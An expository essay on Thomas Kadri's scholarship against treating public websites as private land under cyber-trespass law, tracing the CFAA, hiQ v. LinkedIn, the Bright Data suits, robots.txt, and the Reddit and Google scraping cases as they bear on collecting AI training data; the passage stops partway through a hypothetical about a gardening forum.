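# Thomas Kadri's Scholarship on Website Access and What It Implies for Scraping AI Training Data

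## Kadri's case against treating websites as private land

Thomas Kadri, a law professor at the University of Miami and formerly at the University of Georgia, writes about privacy, free speech and online platforms. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2021) and *Platforms as Blackacres* (2022), he argues that the operator of a website open to the public should not have a landowner's power to decide who may visit it and gather information from it.

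Web scraping is the automated copying of information from websites, usually at scale. Much of it relies on crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages one after another and fetch their contents. Search engines, price-comparison services, and many academics and journalists depend on crawling. AI developers crawl because language models learn from enormous amounts of text, and the open web is the largest source they can easily reach. A site owner may object to the copying, which is mainly a matter for copyright law, or to the visit itself, which is the subject of Kadri's articles. The articles predate the lawsuits over data for training language models, so their implications for AI training are mostly inferred.

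### How a trespass law reached the open web

Kadri criticizes laws that make it a crime or a tort to access a computer or website without permission, which Kadri calls cyber-trespass laws. The main U.S. federal example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Kadri traces it to 1983, when President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who nearly starts a world war after mistaking a Pentagon weapons system for a game. Reagan asked the generals whether the plot was plausible, and Congress later legislated. The statute at first protected only financial records on a narrow set of computers. Congress has since repealed those limits, and the law now imposes criminal and civil liability on anyone who "accesses a computer without authorization" and "obtains" information from it.

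Most of that is easy to satisfy. Practically any computer connected to the internet qualifies, and looking at a page counts as obtaining information. The visitor does not have to intend or cause harm. Liability therefore depends on the meaning of "without authorization", which Congress never defined.

Courts filled the gap with an analogy to land. A landowner may invite one person in and turn another away without giving a reason. Kadri calls the online version "gatekeeper rights," meaning a website owner's legal power to decide who may access the site and gather information from it. Kadri prefers "gatekeeper" to the usual legal term, "right to exclude," because the power to admit favoured visitors matters as much as the power to shut others out.

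A landowner who wants to rely on trespass law has to give notice first, and Kadri finds an online counterpart for each way of doing so. Shouting at someone to get off the lawn is actual notice, and the online equivalent is a cease-and-desist letter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that such a letter made a start-up's further visits unauthorized, even though Facebook users had let the start-up into their accounts. A "No Entry" sign is constructive notice, which binds people whether or not they read it. Its online equivalent is the terms of service, the rules a website sets for its users. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), a court accepted that breaking a platform's rule against lying about one's age or identity could trigger the CFAA, but overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds. A fence gives implicit notice. Its online equivalent is an authentication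 gate, a technical barrier such as a password that lets only certain people in, though some courts have also accepted weaker measures, such as blocking a visitor's internet address.

For shopping malls, parks and other places open to the public, states often require the owner to warn an unwanted visitor personally, and civil rights law prohibits exclusion for some reasons. Many courts dropped these limits online and let website owners exclude anyone for any reason once they had given notice. Kadri calls this the blackacre principle, after the name law teachers give to an imaginary plot of land. The analogy to land did not justify this much protection, because the owner of a shopping mall has less power to exclude visitors.

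The law has changed since Kadri wrote, when *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court's first close look at "authorization" under the CFAA, was still pending. In its 2021 opinion, the Court described authorization in terms of gates that are either up or down. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, a commentary on the decision, predicts that lower courts will stop treating a breach of terms of service as a CFAA violation. It lists as unresolved whether the operator of a public website can create liability by sending a cease-and-desist letter. A federal court in Delaware has since refused Air Canada a preliminary injunction against Seats.aero, a search tool that scrapes airline sites for flights bookable with points. According to *Authorization as Authentication in Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, that court made the CFAA claim depend on a "gate", though the airline had complained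 of a breach of its terms. Posted terms have therefore lost much of their force as a source of trespass liability, but doubt remains about cease-and-desist letters, which AI developers can expect to receive if their crawlers annoy a site's operator.

### Foxes and henhouses

Kadri argues on policy grounds that gatekeeper rights turn private companies into public policymakers. Kadri writes mostly about platforms (sites such as Facebook and Amazon that host what other people post or sell) but adds that much of the analysis applies to any website.

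Website owners can limit competition by keeping rivals and customers away from publicly visible facts. Southwest Airlines used the CFAA against a company that collected fares and flight times from its website. Autoslash, a start-up, tracked car-rental prices and reportedly saved its customers around 25%. Rental agencies blocked it one by one from showing their cars, although the prices were freely available online. Kadri also cites a study of an Israeli law that made grocery stores publish their prices digitally, after which prices fell by about 5%. The study is decent evidence that price transparency helps shoppers, but only indirect evidence about scraping, since the law required the stores to provide the data.

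Kadri's main example on innovation is Power Ventures, the start-up that Facebook sued. It let people use several social networks through one screen. Facebook had around 150 million users when the service appeared. Eleven years later, Facebook had more than two billion and Power Ventures had none. Gobo, a later experiment led by the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman, let people combine their feeds and set their own rules for what they saw, but it could show only the Facebook posts that Facebook chose to release.

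A field experiment by Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky found that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than identical guests with distinctively white names. Kadri counts it among several studies that relied on scraping publicly accessible pages and that embarrassed the companies involved. If access depends on the website owner's consent, a company can decide whether anyone may check it for discrimination. Some platforms do give researchers access, but they choose which ones. Facebook told applicants that their proposals should "align with our mission".

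Kadri argues that website owners never have to follow their own rules, even on privacy, where their case would seem strongest. Because owners decide who has permission, they cannot trespass on their own servers. Federal prosecutors brought no CFAA charge against two former Twitter employees charged with acting as agents for Saudi Arabia, although Twitter staff had looked into more than 6,000 accounts. Kadri suspects that the two may have counted as authorized insiders, but he concedes that no outsider can be sure why prosecutors left out the charge.

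Kadri objects to letting website owners set the rules for access to data, because a company that depends on data will tend to set rules that suit itself. Kadri does not claim that owners always choose badly. The examples show that owners hold this power and have used it selfishly, but they are hand-picked, and Kadri offers no count of the harmful scraping that the same rights prevented. They therefore cannot settle whether the public loses on balance.

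Of Kadri's arguments, the one about selective access applies most easily to AI. A platform would be doing what he describes if it licensed its users' posts to one developer while threatening a university laboratory with a trespass suit over the same public posts. The argument is weaker when the scraper is itself a dominant company seeking more data, because Kadri worries about dominant companies hoarding data.

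### The First Amendment argument

*Platforms as Blackacres* makes the complaint a constitutional one. Kadri opens with a journalist who gathers information from websites to report on harmful technology. The journalist's team had revealed that Amazon hid cheaper deals from shoppers, but the journalist would speak only anonymously because a lawyer feared that the interview would amount to a confession of cyber-trespass.

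Kadri argues that Facebook's wish to keep scrapers out cannot violate the First Amendment, which restrains government, but that a statute enforcing that wish with prison and damages can. He also argues that people have a constitutional interest in reaching information already in the public sphere, since speech and reporting depend on it. Cyber-trespass law, when applied identically to every website, lets a platform cut off that access for any reason, and Kadri concludes that these applications of the law are unconstitutional. He proposes that the law have no force on websites accessible to the general public and give robust privacy protection on all others.

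Much of the argument depends on moving from "public information" to "a right to reach it over the owner's objection", and the precedents make that step hard to defend. In *Sandvig*, academics who wanted to test employment websites for race and gender discrimination challenged the CFAA before starting work. The government replied that the dispute concerned a private actor in a private forum. The judge found some support for this in Supreme Court rulings against people who wanted to hand out leaflets or advertise a strike in shopping centres, according to the passage quoted by Techdirt. Under those rulings, private property does not become public just because the owner invites the public in.

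The analogy is imperfect because leafleters want to speak on the owner's premises, whereas a scraper wants to read what the owner has put on display, although it uses the owner's servers to do so. In 2018, the judge in *Sandvig v. Sessions* let the constitutional claim proceed, calling the researchers' recording of public websites "arguably affected with a First Amendment interest". Two years later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in the same case that the CFAA does not criminalize mere breaches of terms of service, so it never reached the constitutional question or ruled on Kadri's theory. The interest that the judge recognized in 2018 was also tied to research, and *Sandvig* offers little guidance on whether it extends to copying the same pages to train a commercial model.

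### When is a website public?

Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work on computer crime has influenced the courts, proposes a test based on authentication, such as a password. In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) argues that authorization depends on shared understandings of what invades another person's private space. Those understandings are still unsettled online, so Kerr asks judges to pick sensible rules in the meantime. Under the proposed rule, access is unauthorized when the owner requires authentication and the person getting in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. Terms of use and blocked internet addresses are not enough to make access unauthorized, because Kerr regards them as speed bumps on a web that is open by default.

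But some password-protected sites let everyone in. Kadri's example is SSRN, an online repository of academic papers that prompts readers to log in, probably to frustrate automated downloading. Anyone can create an account and then read any paper. Because the sign-up page slows people down but doesn't exclude anyone, Kadri thinks nobody should face jail or a lawsuit for getting past it. Otherwise a site could publish to everyone and still use the law against particular readers. Kerr makes the same exception for sites that accept any username and password.

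Kadri and Kerr therefore agree about most websites, but they draw the rule from different sources. Kerr interprets the CFAA as it stands, while Kadri doubts that its words support the public-private distinction and looks to Congress and the Constitution instead. Kadri's test is also looser. In *Platforms as Blackacres*, public accessibility depends on "the social structure of communicative practices" on a site, which means roughly how people share information there and with whom. A profile that only approved friends can see would be private under this test. Kerr's test is easier to apply because a judge can see whether a page requires a password. Under Kadri's, it is harder to say whether an invitation-only forum with 50,000 members is public.

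Kadri argues that even a site that charges a fee is publicly accessible if anyone who pays can get in. By that reasoning, an AI developer that bought an ordinary newspaper subscription and crawled the archive would not be trespassing. Kadri does not discuss such a case, but he allows that contract and copyright law may give owners more control over what people later do with paywalled material.

### The plan for Congress

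Kadri's first proposal is to amend the CFAA so that it does not apply to publicly accessible websites. Owners could still use technical means to slow or block a crawler, but they could not use trespass law to punish the operator of one that got through. Kadri doubted that owners would respond by moving public pages behind real barriers, because they would lose users and the profits they bring. That was a reasonable guess about social networks in 2021, but it is less reliable for a publisher whose readers can get the substance of an article from a chatbot.

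Narrowing the CFAA for public pages would not have helped Power Ventures, which entered password-protected accounts with the users' consent. Kadri's second proposal is therefore for Congress to require large platforms to interoperate with other services and to protect outsiders who connect without a platform's permission. Kadri starts from the ACCESS Act, a 2019 bill that would have required platforms with 100 million monthly users to let people move their data and to open technical interfaces to competitors. Kadri wants such a law to override both the CFAA and the claims that could substitute for it, including trespass to chattels, a state-law tort of interfering with another's movable property that some courts have applied to computer servers.

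The third proposal is to regulate how public data is collected and used, with rules that also bind the platforms. Kadri cites Clearview AI, which scraped billions of photographs to build a facial-recognition tool, as a warning of what happens without such rules.

Kadri sees some merit in each part alone but insists that they meet the concerns behind the plan "only when pursued together". The first two parts remove a restraint that, however badly designed, stops some harmful scraping, so the third has to replace it. This matters for reading later court decisions, because judges can come close to the CFAA amendment on their own by requiring a gate, but they cannot write a data-privacy statute. A scraper's victory in court therefore achieves only the part of the plan that Kadri considered inadequate alone, and an AI company that cites Kadri for open access is relying on only one of the argument's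 three parts.

### What can be said for the trespass model

The standard defence of such laws is that their purpose is to enforce consent. James Grimmelmann, whose account Kadri sets out with some admiration, observes that "without authorization" refers to what the owner permits rather than to what the user does. A prankster who alters a headline on the *Los Angeles Times* website therefore commits an offence, while an editor who changes it back does not. Laurent Sacharoff thinks the phrase is as clear as "keep off". Defenders argue that if the law may punish a person who refuses to leave a building when told to, it may also punish one who keeps visiting a website after the same warning.

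This is a strong reading of the statute, and Kadri barely contests it. But it doesn't show that the statute is a good one, and not all the scholars who defend the reading like the result. Sacharoff, for example, wants Congress to abolish the CFAA's trespass provision. Kadri answers that an owner's ability to build a fence never obliges the state to add a penalty for climbing it. Adding the penalty is a political choice. It made sense when the internet linked about 2,000 computers and there were no websites, but Kadri thinks it makes little sense for pages that their owners have made public.

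A better defence of property rights online appeals to incentives. MacLeod (2021), in *Cyber Trespass and Property Concepts*, reports that many people who put material online believe nobody will have a reason to post anything worth knowing without legal rights to control or block access. Kadri's reply, which has to be pieced together, is that platforms profit from being open, their users supply much of the value, and copyright and contract remain available. This reply works better for social networks than for newspapers that pay their writers, and AI training has brought newspapers into the dispute. MacLeod also points out that property was never a single right to exclude. The common law developed different trespass doctrines for different resources, and some property rights concern only use. One could therefore accept Kadri's objection to treating every website as private land and still support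 some property rights online.

*The Platform-Property Paradox* (Guggenberger, 2026) supports Kadri's position but covers much more than the CFAA. Guggenberger argues that contracts, intellectual property, privacy rules, anti-hacking laws and platforms' immunity from liability together enclose digital networks, much as English law once enclosed common meadows, and that this enclosure entrenches companies that are already large. The paper cites both of Kadri's articles and notes that Nicholas Nugent disagrees, holding that the internet remains largely unpropertied. If Guggenberger is right, the change Kadri wants to the CFAA would weaken only one of the five sources of enclosure, and a website owner who lost a trespass claim against an AI developer could turn to contract or copyright. Guggenberger also counts large language models among the chokepoints that a handful of companies already control,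 so opening the web to every crawler could strengthen some of those companies.

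## LinkedIn, Meta and X against commercial scrapers

LinkedIn turned to contract in this way. It tried to use the CFAA against hiQ Labs, a start-up that scraped its members' public profiles, lost that argument twice on appeal, and then won on breach of contract. Meta and X later sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and scraping tools, and both relied heavily on their terms of service. *Digital Gatekeepers* appeared after the first hiQ appeal ruling and before the others, so the later rulings are a fair test of the first step in Kadri's plan, which is to stop applying cyber-trespass law to public pages. The disputes were about workforce analytics and resold data, so any conclusions about AI training have to be inferred.

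### hiQ v. LinkedIn

hiQ analysed profiles that LinkedIn members had made visible to everyone and sold the results to employers. Kadri describes two of its products. One predicted which employees other companies were likely to recruit, so that an employer could offer them a bonus to stay. The other summarized a workforce's skills and showed where the gaps were.

LinkedIn gave hiQ notice in every way that trespass law recognizes. It sent a cease-and-desist letter, posted rules that banned collecting information without express permission, and set up technical measures against scrapers in general and hiQ in particular. hiQ then asked a court to stop LinkedIn from blocking its access.

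LinkedIn argued that scraping threatened its members' privacy. But as Kadri points out, LinkedIn was selling access to the same profiles. Recruiters could track particular members and get alerts when those members edited their profiles, and some third parties could export names, employers and locations. LinkedIn also had a commercial motive. After hiQ presented its analytics to LinkedIn employees at a conference, LinkedIn began developing strikingly similar services and then blocked hiQ. The privacy worry could still be valid, since a member might welcome recruiters but not want an employer to learn that they look ready to leave. But LinkedIn's reading of the CFAA would have let it enforce its privacy policy against hiQ while exempting its own customers.

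The trial judge, Edward Chen, granted hiQ a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld the injunction. It found at least a "serious question" about whether the CFAA applied to a website open to the general public. The ruling broke sharply with earlier cases. In a dispute between two student travel companies, the First Circuit had suggested that a line on a homepage reading "no scrapers may be used" would be enough to create liability.

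The Supreme Court then decided *Van Buren*, which concerned a police officer who had searched a police database for an improper purpose. According to Weintraub's *The Continuing Battle Over LinkedIn Profiles*, the Court reasoned that the officer was allowed into that part of the database (in its terms, the gate was up), so his purpose did not make the search a CFAA violation. The Court also vacated the 2019 hiQ ruling and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case.

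In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reached the same result as before. It asked whether hiQ had done something like "breaking and entering". Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Once Again, LinkedIn Can’t Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping* (2022) explains that the judges read the statute's history as protecting only information marked as private by a permission requirement. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reaffirms That Data Scraping From Public Websites Does Not Violate* describes the three groups into which they sorted computers: those open to everyone, which have no gate; those that require permission the visitor has, where the gate is up; and those that require permission the visitor lacks, where the gate is down. Public LinkedIn profiles are on computers in the first group.

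The court in this ruling did not finally decide whether scraping public pages violates the CFAA, though its reasoning strongly suggests that it does not. The appeal was about a preliminary injunction, and Proskauer's *Taking Cue from the Supreme Court’s Van Buren Decision* reports only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether LinkedIn could invoke the statute. Some accounts overstate the ruling, including Fenwick's *HiQ Labs Scrapes by Again*, which reports a holding that such scraping does not violate the CFAA.

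### What counts as a gate

The 2022 hiQ ruling protects scraping of pages that anyone can see without an account. Kadri would go further and treat a site as public if practically anyone can open an account. According to X's later complaint against Bright Data, most of the content on X has been available only to registered users since July 2023. A court following hiQ could easily treat that login requirement as a gate, but under Kadri's test the posts would still be public, and scraping them would not be cyber-trespass.

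X's login requirement also counts against Kadri's prediction that platforms would not hide public pages behind barriers. But X is only one platform, and it may have required logins for reasons unrelated to the CFAA.

Kadri has doubts about the gate approach as a reading of the CFAA. He cites Sacharoff's objection that Congress, in amending the statute over the years, "wiped away" any division between public and private information. If Sacharoff is right, the Ninth Circuit restored a limit that Congress had removed.

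The metaphor is also of little help with measures that slow visitors down without checking who they are. Many sites use CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to tell people from programs, or limit how many pages one internet address can load. In the X case, Judge William Alsup wrote that such measures did not make public posts any less public, but he was ruling on state-law claims, and a judge deciding a CFAA claim could see the measures differently.

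### From trespass to contract

After the 2022 ruling, LinkedIn could still pursue other claims, including trespass to chattels, copyright infringement, misappropriation and breach of contract, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Back in the trial court, Judge Chen ruled for LinkedIn on breach of contract, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta*. The company that had won the best-known American ruling in favor of scrapers therefore lost its case on another ground.

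Contract law was less useful to Meta. Lowenstein's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities* recounts that Bright Data had opened corporate accounts on Facebook and Instagram, partly for marketing, and had accepted both sites' terms, which prohibited users from collecting data by automated means. Bright Data argued that it scraped only what anyone could see without an account.

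The central question was who counted as a user. Meta argued that anyone who visits Facebook uses its physical infrastructure by sending a request to its servers, according to *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* by Farella Braun + Martel, the firm that filed the hiQ case. On that view, Facebook's terms applied to Bright Data whether or not it was logged in. In January 2024 Judge Chen disagreed and granted Bright Data summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. He wrote that the terms "do not apply to and prohibit" scraping of public data while logged off, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data* reports. The terms also had a clause that purported to ban scraping forever, but Meta's claim failed despite it.

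This ruling interpreted Meta's terms, which limits its value to other scrapers. A website owner can rewrite its terms, and X's terms already covered anyone who viewed the site.

### X and the Copyright Act

Four months later, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed X's complaint, but X did better than Meta had on one point. Bright Data argued that it was no longer party to any agreement because it had closed its account. Judge Alsup said this made no difference, because Bright Data knew the terms and kept scraping. California law protects many visitors who never notice the terms linked on a page, but not a sophisticated company that has read them.

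The complaint failed anyway. Alsup divided it into claims about access to X's servers and claims about copying and selling the data on them. The access claims needed proof of harm. For trespass to chattels, California requires that the interference impair the property or deprive its owner of its use for a substantial time. X had done little more than repeat that standard, and its lawyer admitted at the hearing that X did not know the extent of the intrusion.

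The copying claims raised the harder question of preemption, the rule under which federal law displaces conflicting state law. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, but the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly refused to strike down contract claims on that ground. Alsup instead used conflict preemption, which bars a state-law claim if enforcing it would obstruct Congress's goals.

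Under X's terms, users own their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which lets X use the posts but gives it no right to stop others from using them. X was trying to gain that right by banning scraping. Alsup thought this interfered with users' control over their own work, since they had licensed their posts to X partly so that others could share them. The ban would also prevent fair use, the copying that copyright law permits without the owner's consent. And it would give X control over usernames, likes and other material that Congress had left free for anyone to copy. X could have asked its users for ownership or an exclusive licence, but that would have jeopardised its legal protections for hosting other people's content.

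Alsup did not rule out all contract claims. He distinguished X's standard terms, which bind hundreds of millions of people, from a deal negotiated between two sophisticated companies, and suggested that claims to protect users' privacy might survive. X's claims did not protect their privacy, because X sold access to the same posts through a paid interface.

An AI developer could use this reasoning against a platform that hosts other people's writing. It would be less useful against a newspaper that owns its articles, because the newspaper would not be taking control away from the authors. The points about fair use and uncopyrightable facts would still apply. The theory is also fragile because other judges do not have to follow a single trial court. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* approves of the theory but calls the case one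 of very few to use conflict preemption in this way.

### The access claims return

X tried again with new lawyers, and in November 2024 Alsup (2024) revived most of the access claims in a second *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* order. He had to assume that X's allegations were true. X now said that scrapers made up 3% to 5% of its total traffic, but 10% to 20% at some moments and 99% of requests in some parts of the site. It said that some servers failed under the load while others sat idle, because particular servers handle particular kinds of request, and that it spent more than $100 million a year on extra capacity.

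X also alleged that Bright Data used fake accounts and millions of rotating internet addresses, and returned after X blocked it. Alsup found this enough, at this stage, to support claims of trespass to chattels, deceptive business practices and breach of the contract terms on access. X added claims under the CFAA and under anticircumvention law, which forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Bright Data chose not to oppose these two claims for the time being, so Alsup never decided whether they were sound.

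Alsup kept the copying claims out of the case. He compared X to a historian who fills a manuscript with other people's quotations and raw facts. If a second historian takes only those quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated but cannot sue over the copying, however much work it took to collect them.

Part of the order is hard to reconcile with that. X argued that without Bright Data's tools, the company's customers would have had to pay X for the data, and it claimed those lost fees as damage caused by unauthorized access. Alsup let the theory proceed but warned that it might fail once the facts came out. If it succeeded, a platform could sue over access instead of copying and recover the price of data it has no right to control.

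No court is likely to decide the point in this case, because X and Bright Data told the court in June 2025 that they had settled in principle, and the judge paused the case, as Eslinger (2025) reported in *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper*. Bright Data had brought antitrust counterclaims accusing X of monopolizing a market for "public-square data", and the judge had let most of them go ahead in April 2025, according to Law360's case page, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2023).

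### What the owner loses

The change from trespass to contract helped a company in hiQ's position less than the appeal rulings suggested. It helps other people more, because breach of contract does not carry a prison sentence and requires an agreement and, under the California law applied in the X case, damage. A researcher who copies a few thousand job advertisements without logging in may have agreed to nothing and is unlikely to have harmed a server.

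An AI developer is closer to hiQ, because its lawyers can be expected to know a large site's terms and its crawlers may visit often enough to impose real costs. After the X ruling, a cease-and-desist letter helps the site's owner prove that the developer knew the terms, even if the letter creates no CFAA liability. Contract law also leaves owners much of the discretion that Kadri objects to. An owner can sell access to one developer and sue another if it can show agreement and damage.

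Kadri anticipated some of this, mostly in footnotes. In footnote 216, he says that contract and copyright have their own limits, some of them designed to keep those laws consistent with the First Amendment. He also cites a proposal by Eric Goldman, a law professor, that written restrictions on using a server should count under the CFAA only if they are part of a properly formed contract, such as one the visitor must click to accept. If courts applied the same requirement in contract cases, a logged-out scraper would not be bound just by knowing the terms and continuing to scrape. Sites that require an account could still meet the requirement easily, since people usually accept the terms when they register. Contract law would therefore be strongest on the open-registration sites where trespass law would not apply under Kadri's test.

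In footnote 255, Kadri notes the Ninth Circuit's 2019 remark that trespass to chattels might remain available on public websites. He also cites Goldman's warning that CFAA reform would be incomplete unless Congress displaced similar state laws. Kadri acts on that warning only in his interoperability proposal. His amendment for public websites would leave trespass to chattels in place, so even if Congress passed it, X could still bring the server claim that Alsup revived.

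The First Amendment argument probably does not fill the gap. *Platforms as Blackacres* directs it at cyber-trespass law, and extending it to private contracts would be a further step. The extension is not absurd, because a court also uses state power when it enforces a website's terms. But a contract claim holds a scraper to its own agreement, while the CFAA can punish someone who never agreed to anything. That difference is real when the scraper clicked "I agree", but much smaller when it supposedly agreed by visiting a public page after reading a lawyer's letter. A scraper would have the best chance of extending Kadri's argument in the second situation.

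## Robots.txt, Reddit and the crawlers that gather AI training data

Long before any lawyer writes a letter, a site's owner can put up robots.txt, a text file that asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages. To turn away GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect text from the web, the owner needs two lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first line names the crawler, and the slash in the second stands for the whole site. These lines don't affect other crawlers, including those of search engines. A compliant crawler downloads this file first and skips whatever it disallows, but the file does not control the server. If GPTBot requests an article anyway, the server will normally send it, so compliance depends on whoever runs the crawler.

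*Consent in Crisis*, a large 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, gives some idea of how common these bans are, though its figures are now old. It examined the sources of C4, a collection of web text that many developers have used for training. Robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all the text, but at least 28% of the text from the most important and actively maintained sources, which are the ones developers most want. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

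### Ziff Davis and the lawn

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN, Mashable and dozens of other publications, tried to make robots.txt legally enforceable. It publishes nearly two million articles a year, mostly without a paywall, and earns much of its money from advertising. According to Courthouse News, it alleged that GPTBot copied its articles despite the ban in robots.txt and that the bot's activity rose on some of its sites. Ziff Davis based part of its case on the anticircumvention rule in section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing access controls, and did not sue for trespass.

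Judge Sidney Stein (2025) dismissed that claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* for two reasons. First, he reasoned that robots.txt doesn't control access to a page, just as a "keep off the grass" sign doesn't control access to a lawn, because a crawler can fetch the page without a password or any other step. Second, ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires something like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer. Stein distinguished an older case about the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, because the archive's own software obeyed the file and so kept users from seeing the pages.

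Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations about industry practice and changes OpenAI had made to GPTBot, but Stein refused. The publisher's main claim, that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training on its articles, was not part of the motion and remains in the case.

The decision interprets copyright law, so it does not settle what robots.txt means under the CFAA. But *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that the decision casts some doubt on treating the file as a "gate" as *Van Buren* uses the term. In Kadri's terms, robots.txt looks more like a "No Entry" sign than a fence.

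### Reddit's two suits

Reddit sued the AI developer Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025. A footnote in Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against other companies lists the four claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels and unfair competition. None is a copyright or CFAA claim. Reddit alleged that Anthropic trained its models on Reddit posts without a licence, and that its bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so. Anthropic disputes the claims.

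This suit is the closest to the case Kadri's articles would need to cover, because in it a website objects to a crawler gathering training data. Kadri's amendment to the CFAA would not affect any of the four claims. The trespass claim still looks hard to prove on 100,000 requests alone, since Reddit has more than 100 million visitors a day and that many requests spread over months would barely register on its servers.

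In October 2025, Reddit filed a second suit, against Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and three scraping companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy (Bloomberg Government, *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*, 2025). Reddit accused the scraping companies of taking its posts from Google's search results instead of from Reddit. Google guards those results with SearchGuard, an anti-bot system that uses CAPTCHAs and other tests. SerpApi allegedly got past it by making automated searches look human. Reddit also alleged that Perplexity's citations to Reddit increased forty-fold after Reddit told the company to stop.

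Perplexity allegedly used the posts to answer questions, not to train a model, but the legal theory would apply equally to a developer that bypassed the same barrier to collect training data.

In July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the anticircumvention claims to proceed, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the defendants argued that SearchGuard could not "control access" to results that anyone with a browser could read. Engelmayer disagreed and compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a home to residents but not to visitors. He also thought some of the snippets, which ran to several sentences, could be original enough for copyright.

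Reddit's users generally own the copyright in what they post, but this did not defeat the suit because section 1203 of the same act lets "any person injured" by a violation sue. Engelmayer accepted that Reddit might have lost money because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence. He also gave weight to the potential harm to Reddit's reputation if scrapers undermined its delete button, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and fertility.

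Engelmayer dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition as preempted by copyright law. Stein had dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim on the same ground. A California court may rule differently, but after these rulings, contract and trespass to chattels are the safer claims in Reddit's case against Anthropic.

### Google v. SerpApi

Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 over the same barrier and under the same law, but has been much less successful. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in northern California has dismissed its complaint twice.

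In July 2026 she permanently rejected the claim about ordinary search results, because the statute does not protect a lock on links and facts, which are not copyrighted works. Google could try again over results that contain copyrighted material, such as licensed images, but it would have to show that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard. PPC Land's *Google's SerpApi case forces its licensing deals into the open* explains that permission to display a work does not by itself imply permission to put a lock on it.

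Google's amended complaint relied on its Reddit licence, two unnamed content partners and its own privacy policy. On November 9 Gonzalez Rogers found all of them inadequate, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until November 30 to amend again. In *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, Schwartz (2026) stresses that the judge did not rule the scraping lawful. She accepted that disguising a program as an ordinary browser, rotating internet addresses and solving CAPTCHAs can count as circumvention.

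The two judges reached different results about the same barrier and, in part, the same licence. The different results seem to stem largely from what each company alleged. Reddit cited its agreement with its users and specific terms requiring Google to protect the posts, whereas Google had at first said little more than that it had licences. All these rulings came before trial and took the plaintiff's allegations as true. A platform with creative posts and carefully drafted contracts can probably get an anticircumvention claim past this stage, but one that mostly publishes prices or flight times probably can't.

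### When the code becomes a legal right

Under Kadri's amendment, a website owner could still post a robots.txt ban or block GPTBot's IP addresses, but a CFAA suit over access to pages the public can read would fail.

Section 1201 undoes much of this. If a CAPTCHA counts as an access control, a site's owner can write the barrier in code and then ask a court to penalize anyone who gets around it. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Novaknown reports that SerpApi multiplied the minimum by Google's own count of its searches and got $7.06 trillion. Google will never collect anything like that, but a start-up would have to take the threat seriously.

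Engelmayer's comparison to a home is also the kind of analogy Kadri attacks. Google's results page is open to practically everyone, so a shopping mall would be a better comparison. A fair reply is that a mall can admit shoppers and still turn away someone who arrives with a thousand trolleys. Kadri could accept that as a reason to let Google block the crawler, but it is a weaker reason to let Google sue over each visit without showing any damage.

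Kadri's proposed amendment deals with cyber-trespass laws, so it would not change section 1201. The interoperability proposal, which reaches beyond the CFAA, might help a rival search tool, but it would be hard to apply to a developer that copies a site's text into a training set and never connects to the site again.

Authors Alliance's *Anticircumvention Law is Not the Right Solution to Webscraping*, written before the Google and Reddit rulings, rejects this use of copyright law altogether. It argues that Reddit and Google mostly do not own the material they are trying to restrict, and that companies with sophisticated barriers would gain control over facts and over copying that counts as fair use. It also objects that Section 1201 would protect Google, which can afford SearchGuard, but not a small archive that has only a robots.txt file and could be knocked offline by a surge of bots. Authors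 Alliance would leave real harm from scraping to contract and tort law, where the owner has to prove damage.

The point about small archives is hard to rebut. The claim that platforms would get "absolute authority" now looks too strong, because Google lost because it lacked both copyrighted material and the copyright owners' consent. But Reddit's success shows that a platform with good legal advice may be able to meet both conditions through its contracts.

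### A forum with one paying customer

Suppose a gardening forum lets anyone open an account, though most threads are visible without one. Its robots.txt file bars AI crawlers, its terms forbid AI training, and it has sold one large developer a licence to the whole archive. A second developer crawls the forum without a licence.

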